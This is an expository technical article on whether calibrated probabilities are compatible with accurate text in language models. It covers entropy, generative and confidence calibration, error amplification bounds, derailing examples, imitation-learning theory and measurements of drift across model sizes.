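# Whether Calibrated Probabilities Are Compatible with Accurate Text in Language Models

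## What do "calibrated" and "accurate" mean for a model that writes text?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models with further training, and they write by drawing one token after another according to these probabilities.

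Roughly, a probability is calibrated when it matches how often the event happens. Two papers relate calibration to the quality of a model's text, but they use "calibrated" for different properties and address different errors. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes calibration as a way to correct generated text whose statistics drift from those of human writing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connects calibration with hallucination, the generation of plausible but false statements.

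### One distribution that predicts and writes

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution $q$ over sequences of tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole sequence into next-token probabilities:

$$q(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities can be used directly as a prediction. To generate text, one draws a token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, so later probabilities depend partly on the model's own output. If the first draw gives "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability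 of 0.77.

The same probabilities can be used to predict text or to generate it, but people want different things from the two. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes the whole sentence from scratch has almost certainly made it up.

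### Log loss, entropy and the gap between them

Let $p$ be the true distribution of human text. Nobody can write $p$ down, but anyone can sample from it by collecting documents. The *log loss* of a model, also called cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability per token that it gives to such documents:

$$L(p,q)=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[-\log q(w_1,\dots,w_T)\right]$$

Lower is better. A model that gave every real next token a probability of 1 would have a log loss of zero.

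*Perplexity* is the exponential of log loss, or the effective number of choices for the next token. The same textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives perplexities on held-out articles for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal. The model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, the one that conditions on the previous word has 170, and the one that conditions on the previous two words has 109. In 2019, Braverman and colleagues put the perplexity of the best models of the time between 10 and 30.

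Some of that uncertainty belongs to the language, since even a reader who knew $p$ exactly could not guess every word. *Entropy* measures this part. It is $H(p)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}[-\log p(w_1,\dots,w_T)]$, and dividing by the length gives the *entropy rate*, $H(p)/T$, the average uncertainty per token given everything before it. (Strictly, the entropy rate of a language is the limit of this quantity as the text grows without end.) What remains is the fault of the model. The *KL divergence* measures it:

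$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(w_1,\dots,w_T)}{q(w_1,\dots,w_T)}\right]$$

The three quantities fit together exactly. For any text, $-\log q = -\log p + \log (p/q)$. Averaging both sides over human text and dividing by $T$ gives

$$L(p,q)=\frac{H(p)}{T}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{T}$$

KL divergence is never negative, so log loss cannot fall below the entropy rate of the language. It equals the entropy rate only when $q$ equals $p$.

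A toy language adapted from *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this. Its vocabulary is red, blue and green, and each word in a text is drawn independently with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively. Four models predict each word. The figures are in bits per word (logarithms to base 2), except perplexity, which is 2 raised to the log loss.

| Model | Red / blue / green | Log loss | KL divergence | Perplexity | Entropy of the model's own text |
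|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.922 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.922 |
| Hedged | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.054 | 0.132 | 2.08 | 1.371 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.986 | 0.064 | 1.98 | 0.569 |
| Uniform | 1/3 each | 1.585 | 0.663 | 3.00 | 1.585 |

In every row, log loss is the language's entropy of 0.922 plus the KL divergence. The last column is the entropy of $q$, which measures how uncertain the model is over text that it generates. Log loss averages $-\log q$ over human text, while this entropy averages it over the model's text, so the two can differ. They differ for the hedged model and the overconfident one, but they are equal for the uniform model, which is the worst predictor of the four.

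### Calibration and the weather forecaster

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid explained calibration using a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when he says 30 percent, and the same match holds for every other probability he uses. His calibration curve plots the observed share of rainy days against the announced probability. If he is well calibrated, the curve is the diagonal.

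Dawid also noted how little this guarantees. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day passes the test. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says 30 percent every day. Another says 90 percent on 50 days, of which 45 turn out wet, and 10 percent on the other 150, of which 15 turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster's probabilities are closer to 0 and 100 percent, a quality statisticians call sharpness. Log loss does distinguish the two forecasters, averaging 0.88 bits a day for the first and 0.47 for the second.

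The model with a perplexity of 962 is the language counterpart of the constant forecaster, because it gives each word its overall frequency regardless of the preceding words. Adding a little context does not improve the text much. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which condition on the previous two tokens, are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly generate gibberish. A trigram sample in *N-gram Language Models* includes the phrase "two hundred four oh six three percent of the rates of interest stores". So for a model that writes text, useful notions of calibration have to concern something larger than the next token.

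### Three things that can be calibrated

**Entropy calibration** holds when a model's entropy over its own generated text equals its log loss on human text, $H(q)/T = L(p,q)$. In the toy table, the hedged model fails because its entropy is too high, and the overconfident model fails because its entropy is too low. Both failures also occur in real text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had the open model Qwen2.5-14B continue Wikipedia articles and sorted the results by entropy. The low-entropy excerpts include a numbered list of storm names that runs on and on. The high-entropy excerpts include the line "Polymorphous wonders of the Cross Shades Align by universal rights". The readable excerpts lie in between, at an entropy of about a dozen effective choices per token.

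Calibration in this sense is only loosely related to a weather forecaster's calibration. Cao and colleagues start their definition from a classifier whose confidence should match how often it is right. They then score with log loss instead of right or wrong, so entropy takes the place of confidence. Finally, they compare only the overall averages instead of requiring a match at each level of confidence. The resulting requirement is weak enough that the uniform model in the table meets it.

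**Generative calibration** holds when the pieces of information that a model generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in real text. Suppose a model generates each of ten thousand different lunch reports with a probability of one in a million. If it is calibrated in this sense, those reports also have an average frequency of one in a million in human writing, though some may be fairly common and others may never appear. Kalai and Vempala defined generative calibration over facts because a single fact can be worded in many ways, which makes the probability of any one wording uninformative.

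A model has **confidence calibration**, the kind closest to the forecaster's, when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The confidence is the largest group's share of the answers. If that share is 70 percent on each of a thousand questions, a calibrated model gets about 700 of the questions right. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats these stated percentages as a separate measurement from the probabilities of the text itself.

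*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of miscalibration, including failure to sample from a distribution that the prompt specifies. For example, when someone asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random number between 1 and 10, it may answer 7 more than 60 percent of the time. People also favor 7, so a model could match human text well and still fail this test. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies which target the model's probabilities should match.

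### Three ways for text to be accurate

Language model developers often call a model accurate when it has **low log loss**, or equivalently a small KL divergence from human text. The trigram model above is more accurate than the bigram model in this sense, with a perplexity of 109 compared to 170. At each step of the measurement, the model predicts the next token of a human-written passage, so log loss does not directly test anything the model has written.

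Accuracy can also mean that **long generated text resembles human text**, both statistically and to a reader. A continuation of an encyclopedia article is accurate in this sense if it still reads like an encyclopedia article a thousand tokens later. One medium-entropy excerpt from Cao and colleagues comes close over a short stretch. It describes a television game show called *Idiotest* in smooth, ordinary Wikipedia prose, but it gives conflicting dates, with the show debuting on August 13, 2014, and an official showcase "the following evening on August 19".

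Text is accurate in the everyday sense when it makes **true statements**. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong. Each date looked plausible, and no reader could have told from the wording that it was wrong.

A model can also avoid falsehoods and still predict text badly. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model never states a falsehood if it always outputs "I don't know" or only recites documents from an error-free training set. Both models are terrible estimates of the distribution of human text, because the first gives almost no probability to anything people write and the second gives none to any document outside its training set.

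### Base models and post-training

It also matters which stage of training a claim is about. In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters to lower its log loss on a large collection of text. The entropy of that text is fixed, so lowering the log loss also lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The result is a *base model*, an estimate of how people write. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions if similar text usually continues that way. *Post-training* is everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning, in which developers continue training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that people or automatic graders prefer. Developers use these later stages to make answers more useful, so a post-trained model's probabilities need not estimate how often people would write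 a given thing. They may also stop tracking how often the model is right. Kalai and Vempala reprint curves from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam fits its results less well after reinforcement learning than before. The definitions of calibration apply to both kinds of model, but a theorem that assumes a close fit to human text applies primarily to base models.

Three senses of "calibrated" and three of "accurate" make nine pairs, and whether the two properties are compatible depends on the pair.

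## Why can a model that predicts text well drift when it writes?

When a model continues its own text, one odd choice can create a context that rarely occurs in human text, and log loss barely measures how the model behaves there. A model can therefore predict text well and still write long passages that don't resemble human writing. Braverman and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between prediction quality and resemblance to human writing, as measured by entropy calibration.

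### From prediction error to a bound on drift

Suppose a model $q$ has a KL divergence from human text $p$ of at most $\varepsilon$ per token, so that $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le \varepsilon T$ over a text of $T$ tokens. Its log loss is the average of $f(w)=-\log q(w)$ over texts $w$ drawn from $p$, and the entropy of its own text is the average of the same function over texts drawn from $q$. Bounding the difference between them therefore means bounding how much the average of $f$ can change when $q$ replaces $p$.

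If $|f(w)|\le B$ for every sequence $w$, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_p f-\mathbb{E}_q f\right|=\left|\sum_w (p(w)-q(w))f(w)\right|\le B\sum_w|p(w)-q(w)|\le B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first inequality replaces $f$ with its largest possible size. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence.

The trouble is that $-\log q(w)$ has no largest value, because a model can give some sequence a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Braverman and colleagues get around this by mixing in a little uniform noise. With a vocabulary of $M$ words there are $M^T$ possible sequences, and the smoothed model is

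$$q_\varepsilon(w)=(1-\varepsilon)\,q(w)+\frac{\varepsilon}{M^T}$$

Every sequence now has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/M^T$, so $-\log q_\varepsilon(w)$ is at most $T\log M+\log(1/\varepsilon)$. That is the $B$ the inequality needs. The noise costs very little. Since $q_\varepsilon(w)\ge(1-\varepsilon)q(w)$, the log loss of a whole text rises by at most $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is below $2\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is under one half. The KL divergence per token therefore stays below $(1+2/T)\varepsilon$. (The 2019 preprint has $1+1/T$ here, which is slightly too small, and Braverman and colleagues corrected it in the version published in 2020.)

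Substituting this $B$ and dividing by $T$ gives the amplification bound:

$$\left|L(p,q_\varepsilon)-\frac{H(q_\varepsilon)}{T}\right|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The correction changes $T+1$ to $T+2$, which makes no practical difference. Cao and colleagues restate the result for a single position. The entropy at step $t$ can differ from the log loss by as much as $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}$, ignoring constants, so the gap can grow as the text gets longer even if the error per token stays fixed.

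The bound is informative only when the model is very accurate. Log loss and entropy both lie between zero and the factor in large brackets, so they can never differ by more than that factor. The theorem tightens this limit only when the square root is below 1, which requires a KL divergence of less than about half a nat over the whole text. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) For 1,000 tokens, that means less than 0.0005 nats per token. If the language's true perplexity is 20, the model's perplexity would have to be below 20.01. At $\varepsilon=1/T$ the square root is about 1.4, so the bound is vacuous.

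*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar threshold for a different property of generated text, the chance that two sampled responses match. Its bound also grows with the square root of the length when the KL divergence per token is fixed, and it is informative only when the total divergence is below one nat.

### A small chance of derailing

Braverman and colleagues show with an example that the vacuous bound is not just the result of a weak proof. In their example, a model starts out generating from the true distribution, but at each step it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to words drawn uniformly at random. For instance, $T$ could be 1,000, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a true perplexity of 20.

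This model predicts human text nearly as well as possible. At each step it puts a thousandth of its probability on derailing, so the real next word gets about 0.999 times the probability it should have. The extra log loss is $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats per token, which raises the perplexity from 20 to 20.02.

The text it writes is another matter. The chance that the model is still on track at token $t$ is $0.999^t$. Averaged over all 1,000 positions, 63.2 percent of tokens come from the true distribution, with an entropy of $\log 20\approx 3.00$ nats, and 36.8 percent are random, with an entropy of $\log 50{,}000\approx 10.82$ nats. The average is

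$$0.632\times 3.00+0.368\times 10.82\approx 5.88\text{ nats}$$

and the perplexity of the generated text is about 360. Most of the damage comes late:

| Position in the text | Chance that the model has derailed | Perplexity at that position |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Token 100 | 10% | 42 |
| Token 500 | 39% | 440 |
| Token 1,000 | 63% | 2,800 |

KL divergence misses this because it averages over human text. People almost never write hundreds of random words in a row, so the measure reflects only the small amount of probability the model diverts at each step. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own text and would be very large here. But computing it requires the probability that $p$ gives to text nobody wrote, which a collection of human documents does not provide.

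So good prediction does not guarantee stable writing, but a good predictor does not have to drift. The theorem only limits the size of the gap between the entropy and the log loss, so the entropy could also fall below the log loss. A small change to the example removes the drift. Suppose the model has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a random word, but then continues as if the mistake had not happened. Its log loss on human text is about the same as before, but the perplexity of its own text is only 20.3. The two models differ in what they do after a mistake, which log loss on human text hardly measures.

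Cao and colleagues offer a toy model, based on rare words, of why a trained model might derail. The toy model writes normally as long as every token in the context appeared at least twice in training. If it writes a token that appeared only once, it draws everything afterwards from a high-entropy distribution. Average entropy therefore climbs at a rate proportional to the chance of writing such a token. The mechanism is plausible, since a model has little basis for predicting what follows an unfamiliar context, but this toy model too assumes that the failure is permanent.

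### What imitation learning says about length

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars ran into this problem earlier. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. A language model fits this description if each token is an action, the text so far is the situation and the human writer is the expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains only on recordings of the expert, just as next-token prediction trains only on human text.

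If a car trained to imitate an expert driver departs from the expert's behavior with probability $e$ at each of $T$ steps, and its first mistake leaves it in a ditch for the rest of the trip, it loses about $eT^2/2$ steps on average. With $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, that is about 5 steps, compared to 0.1 if the car recovered at once. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) recounts the classic results. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed that this quadratic growth can occur even in an environment with three states. A year later, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert shows what to do in situations the learner itself has reached. With DAgger, the loss grows only linearly with $T$, provided that a single bad action does limited damage once the expert takes over. Ordinary pretraining has no counterpart to DAgger, because a collection of documents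 does not show how a person would continue from a model's mistake.

Foster and colleagues then proved that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from recordings. The older analysis counted wrong actions one step at a time. Log loss, by contrast, adds up over the whole text, so minimizing it amounts to choosing the model that makes complete texts most probable. They measure the error of the result by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole texts,

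$$h^2(p,q)=\sum_w\left(\sqrt{p(w)}-\sqrt{q(w)}\right)^2$$

which lies between 0 and 2 no matter how long the texts are. Suppose training selects from $N$ candidate models, one of which is exactly right, using $n$ independent texts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected model $\hat q$ satisfies

$$h^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound does not depend on the length $T$. The distance $h$ also limits the loss of quality, because the model's average on any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of coherence, is at most $h$ below the human average. $200\log(N/\delta)$ training texts are enough to keep this gap below 0.1, whether each text has 100 tokens or 10,000.

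This is consistent with the amplification bound. Braverman and colleagues hold the error per token fixed, so the total error grows with length. Here training controls the total error, so the error per token has to shrink as texts get longer. The derailing model's deficit of 0.001 nats per token is hard to notice, but it adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which makes a typical human document of that length about 2.7 times as probable under the true distribution as under the model. If training compared only these two, a single document would usually be enough to favor the true distribution.

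The guarantee requires that the number of candidates not grow with length and that the score have a fixed range. The first condition is reasonable for a transformer, the usual design of language models, because it applies the same parameters at every position. Foster and colleagues prove that if the score instead adds up over tokens, and the expert acts partly at random, as human writers do in this framework, keeping the total shortfall fixed can take a number of training texts proportional to $T^2$.

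Finally, one of the candidates has to be exactly right. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. The shortfall did not grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it grew in their one language task, closing a series of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which needed a more complex network to represent longer bracket sequences.

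*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that length has a similarly small effect when a learner must work out an unknown next-token rule and sees only the last token of each output. Under mild conditions, the number of mistakes it makes while learning grows no faster than the logarithm of the output's length. This bound covers mistakes made during training, so a trained model may still drift.

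### When none of the candidates is right

No practical language model can represent the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution with that of the best candidate model. When the model is trained with log loss, the ratio of the first distance to the second can grow in proportion to the length of the text, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

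Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple example. A model writes sequences of $T$ bits and has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. There are two contexts. The rare one occurs one time in $T$, and its true sequence is all ones. In the common one, the true bits are fair coin flips. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the model writes a one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ in the rare context and $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt{T})$ in the common one. Setting $\theta=0$ makes the model exactly right in the common context, but it then writes fair coin flips in the rare one too. The squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution and the true one is then only about $2/T$.

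Log loss is lowest at $\theta=1$. When $T=10{,}000$, the rare context appears in only one of every 10,000 sequences but contributes 10,000 tokens when it does, so raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss there by an average of 0.38 nats per sequence. It raises the loss in the common context by only about 0.125 nats. Training therefore leads to $\theta=1$, and ones make up 50.25 percent of the bits in the common context instead of 50 percent. Over 10,000 bits, this small change shifts the expected number of ones by half a standard deviation. The squared Hellinger distance rises from 0.0002 to about 0.06, a factor of roughly 300. Raising $\theta$ does not fix the rare context either, since the model still has practically no chance of writing 10,000 ones in a row.

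The bits in this example do not depend on earlier bits, so errors do not accumulate. Length still matters because log loss adds up over tokens, so a rare context with many badly predicted tokens can outweigh a common one. A model can therefore write worse long text because of how training weighs errors, as well as because it conditions on its own mistakes.

The amplification can be avoided in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a known statistical method, the ρ-estimator, keeps the ratio constant by comparing candidate models with one another over whole sequences, but the optimization it requires is impractical for large models. They also prove that any method that fits a model one position at a time can have a ratio proportional to length, although their proof uses a case where the best candidate's error is $2^{-T}$, so small that the amplified error hardly matters. For a class of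 simple models that write bits using fixed features, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm whose ratio grows only with the square root of length. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is a ratio of 100 instead of 10,000, up to constants. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it has to return a model from the class. Neural networks learn their own features, so neither result applies to them directly.

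Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, call this linear growth a "metric-induced artifact". When error is measured by KL divergence instead of Hellinger distance, log-loss training comes within a constant factor of the best candidate at any length. In their analysis, length increases only the error that comes from limited data, which more data can reduce.

Both sets of theorems hold because "best candidate" means something different in each. In the coin-flip example, every value of $\theta$ has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 nats per sequence, and $\theta=1$ is the best choice by that measure. KL divergence is the natural measure for a model that only predicts. Hellinger distance is more informative for a model that writes, since a small value means that the model's texts are hard to tell from real ones. Even the lowest available KL divergence can be far too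 large to guarantee that, as the amplification bound showed.

### Do errors have to compound exponentially?

A popular argument that long outputs are hopeless for any model that writes one token at a time uses correct arithmetic but doubtful premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2023, describing such models in his title as "exponentially diverging and doomed". The argument assumes that each token has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, so the chance that $n$ tokens are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. With a 1 percent error rate, this is 37 percent after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

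The argument needs a definition of "wrong." *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes it for prompts with a unique correct response, which suits a multiplication problem better than an essay. In a language with a perplexity of 20, even a sample from the true distribution would match a typical 1,000-token passage with a probability of only about $20^{-1000}$, so it would almost always fail an exact-match test despite containing no errors.

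Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, allows for this by counting an output as acceptable if it stays within some tolerance of a reference answer, measured by meaning or by failed tests, for example. The chance of an acceptable output of length $T$ is then at most $e^{-cT}$ (with $e$ now the base of natural logarithms). This bound depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that later tokens can never bring the output closer to the reference, and the second is that each step has a probability of at least $c$ of introducing a mistake that alone makes the output unacceptable. The derailing model meets both assumptions, and its chance of staying on track falls exponentially. The first assumption fails if a model can recover from its mistakes. The second fails if the error rate per token shrinks as texts get longer, as it does under the guarantee of Foster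 and colleagues.

Majumdar also argues that code withstands errors better than poetry, because most dependencies in code are local while a poem's rhymes and tone link distant words. This is a reasonable intuition, but the theorem behind it doesn't fully support it. The theorem assumes that an error harms later tokens in proportion to how strongly they depend on it, and in the local case it limits the rate of exponential decline but doesn't rule the decline out. More practically, local errors are easier to catch. A checker that repairs the text partway through stops an early mistake from affecting everything after it, and a program is much easier to check at that stage than a poem.

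Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the premise that all tokens are equally risky. They divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which become easier as context builds up:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text are key. If only those tokens can go wrong, at a rate of 1 percent each, a 1,000-token text is correct about 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent if every token can go wrong at that rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent, the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, the number of key tokens, $k$, has to grow more slowly than the text. They offer this as a hypothesis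 and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also point out that sampling several answers and taking a majority vote greatly improves results on math problems. This is weak evidence against compounding, because if 37 percent of the samples are right and the wrong ones are spread over many answers, the vote will usually pick the right answer even if errors compound exactly as LeCun described.

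More fundamentally, drift depends on how much of each error carries over to the next step. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calculates this for models that predict a hidden state, a list of numbers summarizing the text so far, and feed their predictions back in. In the simplest case, each step keeps a fraction $a$ of the existing error and adds a new random error. After $k$ steps, the expected squared error is $(1-a^{2k})/(1-a^2)$ times that of a single step. For 100 steps, this factor is 1.3 if $a=0.5$, 44 if $a=0.99$, 100 if errors persist unchanged, and about 170,000 if each error grows by 5 percent per step. The one-step error is the same in all four cases, so a test that always supplies the correct preceding text cannot distinguish them.

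## How far do real models drift, and do larger models drift less?

In 2019, Braverman and colleagues measured drift in four language models. They gave each model a piece of human text to continue, sampled more than 500 continuations and computed the model's perplexity on its own text at the 700th word. If a model doesn't drift, that perplexity should be about the same as its perplexity on human text.

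| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity of its own text at word 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The first two models are LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and the other two are transformers. All four had a higher perplexity on their own text than on human text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had the lowest perplexity on human text but drifted the most, by a factor of 2.6, compared with only 1.2 for the other transformer. This doesn't show that better predictors drift more, because the models also differ in their training and test text. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's data, so Braverman and colleagues tested the model on several New York Times articles.

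The table also compares one late position in the generated text with an average over all positions in human text. This comparison is fair only if human text is about equally predictable at every position.

### Does human text stay equally predictable?

In 2002, the computational linguists Genzel and Charniak proposed that it does, and called this the principle of entropy rate constancy. Their argument divides the text before a word $X$ into the last few words, $L$, and everything earlier, $C$:

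$$H(X\mid L,C)=H(X\mid L)-I(X;C\mid L)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the word given all the preceding text. The last term, the mutual information, is how much the distant context reduces that uncertainty. Genzel and Charniak had no model that could estimate the left side, but they could estimate $H(X\mid L)$ with n-gram models, which use only the last few words, and they found that it rose over the course of a document. Constancy predicts this rise because later words have more distant context. The mutual information should therefore grow, and the left side can stay constant only if $H(X\mid L)$ grows with it.

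Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, pointed out that the total could rise or fall while the n-gram figure rises. They estimated the total directly with GPT-2 models that condition on the whole document so far. In all three news collections, it fell sharply over the first words. It then declined slowly in New York Times articles, rose again and leveled off in web news, and rose slowly before declining in an Arabic newspaper. They found no clear support for the hypothesis that the total stays constant.

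Cao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the entropy of human text is stable, which overstates what it found. Their results don't depend on that claim, because they compare generated and human text at the same positions. They also give each model 128 tokens of real text before measuring, which skips most of the steep early drop. They find that log loss on human text is flat or falls slightly after that. If the same is true of the 2019 test texts, the real gaps at word 700 are slightly larger than the table shows.

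### Entropy curves for nineteen base models

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models: seven Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), three Llama 2 models (7 to 70 billion) and five Pythia models (0.41 to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories by Reddit users from WritingPrompts, and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. Each model was tested on 5,000 examples per dataset, with samples of up to 1,024 tokens.

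The calibration error is the model's entropy per token, estimated from its samples, minus its log loss on the human-written continuations. An error of 0.5 nats means the model's perplexity on its own text is about 1.65 times its perplexity on human text. GPT-2's factor of 2.6 corresponds to 0.95 nats, though it was measured at a single late position instead of averaged over the text.

The entropy curves rise well above the log loss curves, and the gap widens as the text gets longer. On Wikipedia articles and stories, entropy grows about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. On code, entropy grows more slowly in larger models. Larger models still predict better, so a 70-billion-parameter model can write better text at every position than a 1-billion-parameter model while drifting at a similar rate.

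Rising entropy usually means worse text. Cao and colleagues scored excerpts with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. The scores dropped when entropy was too high or too low. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, show that entropy leaves its usual range within individual samples that turn repetitive or incoherent.

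The average curve can hide differences between individual texts. In the excerpts Cao and colleagues print from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, entropy ranges from 0.07 to 7.6 nats per token, or from about 1 effective choice to about 2,000. A steadily rising average could mean that every text is getting slightly worse or that a growing minority has become incoherent.

The measurement also has a technical flaw. Cao and colleagues generated text with the full-precision models but computed the probabilities with copies compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The entropy estimate therefore includes the KL divergence between the two versions, and compression also changes the log loss on human text. The net effect is probably small compared with the gaps they found, but it could affect comparisons between model sizes if compression harms small models more than large ones.

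### Why more data might help so little

To explain why size makes so little difference, Cao and colleagues use the toy model of derailing, in which a model goes permanently off track once it writes a token that appeared only once in its training data. Suppose the model writes such a token with probability $r$ at each step, and derailing raises the entropy by $C$ nats. After $t$ steps, the model has derailed with probability $1-(1-r)^t$, which is close to $rt$ while $rt$ is small. Average entropy at step $t$ is then about $Crt$ above normal, and the average error over a text of $T$ tokens is about $CrT/2$. The error is proportional to $r$, so its improvement depends on how fast $r$ falls as the training data grow.

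The toy model sees $m$ training tokens and writes each token as often as it saw it. A token that it saw once therefore has a probability of $1/m$, and $r$ is the number of such tokens divided by $m$. (This is the singleton rate, which also appears in the theory of hallucination.) If token $i$ has a true probability of $p_i$, the chance of seeing it exactly once is $mp_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$. On average, then,

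$$r=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$$

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has probability $p_i=Z/i^{\alpha}$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\alpha$ means frequencies fall off faster, leaving less probability for rare words.

A rough argument gives the scaling. The tokens seen once are mostly those with a probability near $1/m$. Setting $Z/i^\alpha=1/m$ puts them around rank $(Zm)^{1/\alpha}$, so their number grows in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha}$. Each has a probability of about $1/m$, which makes $r$ proportional to $m^{1/\alpha}/m=m^{1/\alpha-1}$. Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting $u=mZ/i^\alpha$ confirms this and supplies the constant:

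$$r\approx\frac{1}{\alpha}\,Z^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The formula holds for an unlimited vocabulary and $\alpha$ above 1.

With $\alpha=1.5$, tokens seen once account for 0.94 percent of a million training tokens and 0.094 percent of a billion. With $\alpha=1.1$, the same increase in data only reduces the share from 32 percent to 17 percent. With more data, some rare tokens appear again, but new ones also appear for the first and only time. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, these new tokens nearly offset the gain.

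### Predicted and fitted exponents

Cao and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ for each dataset from its 5,000 most common words and used the formula to predict how calibration error should change with scale. They plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the parameter count and fitted a straight line for each model family. The slope of the line is the exponent, and a more negative slope means the error falls faster as models grow.

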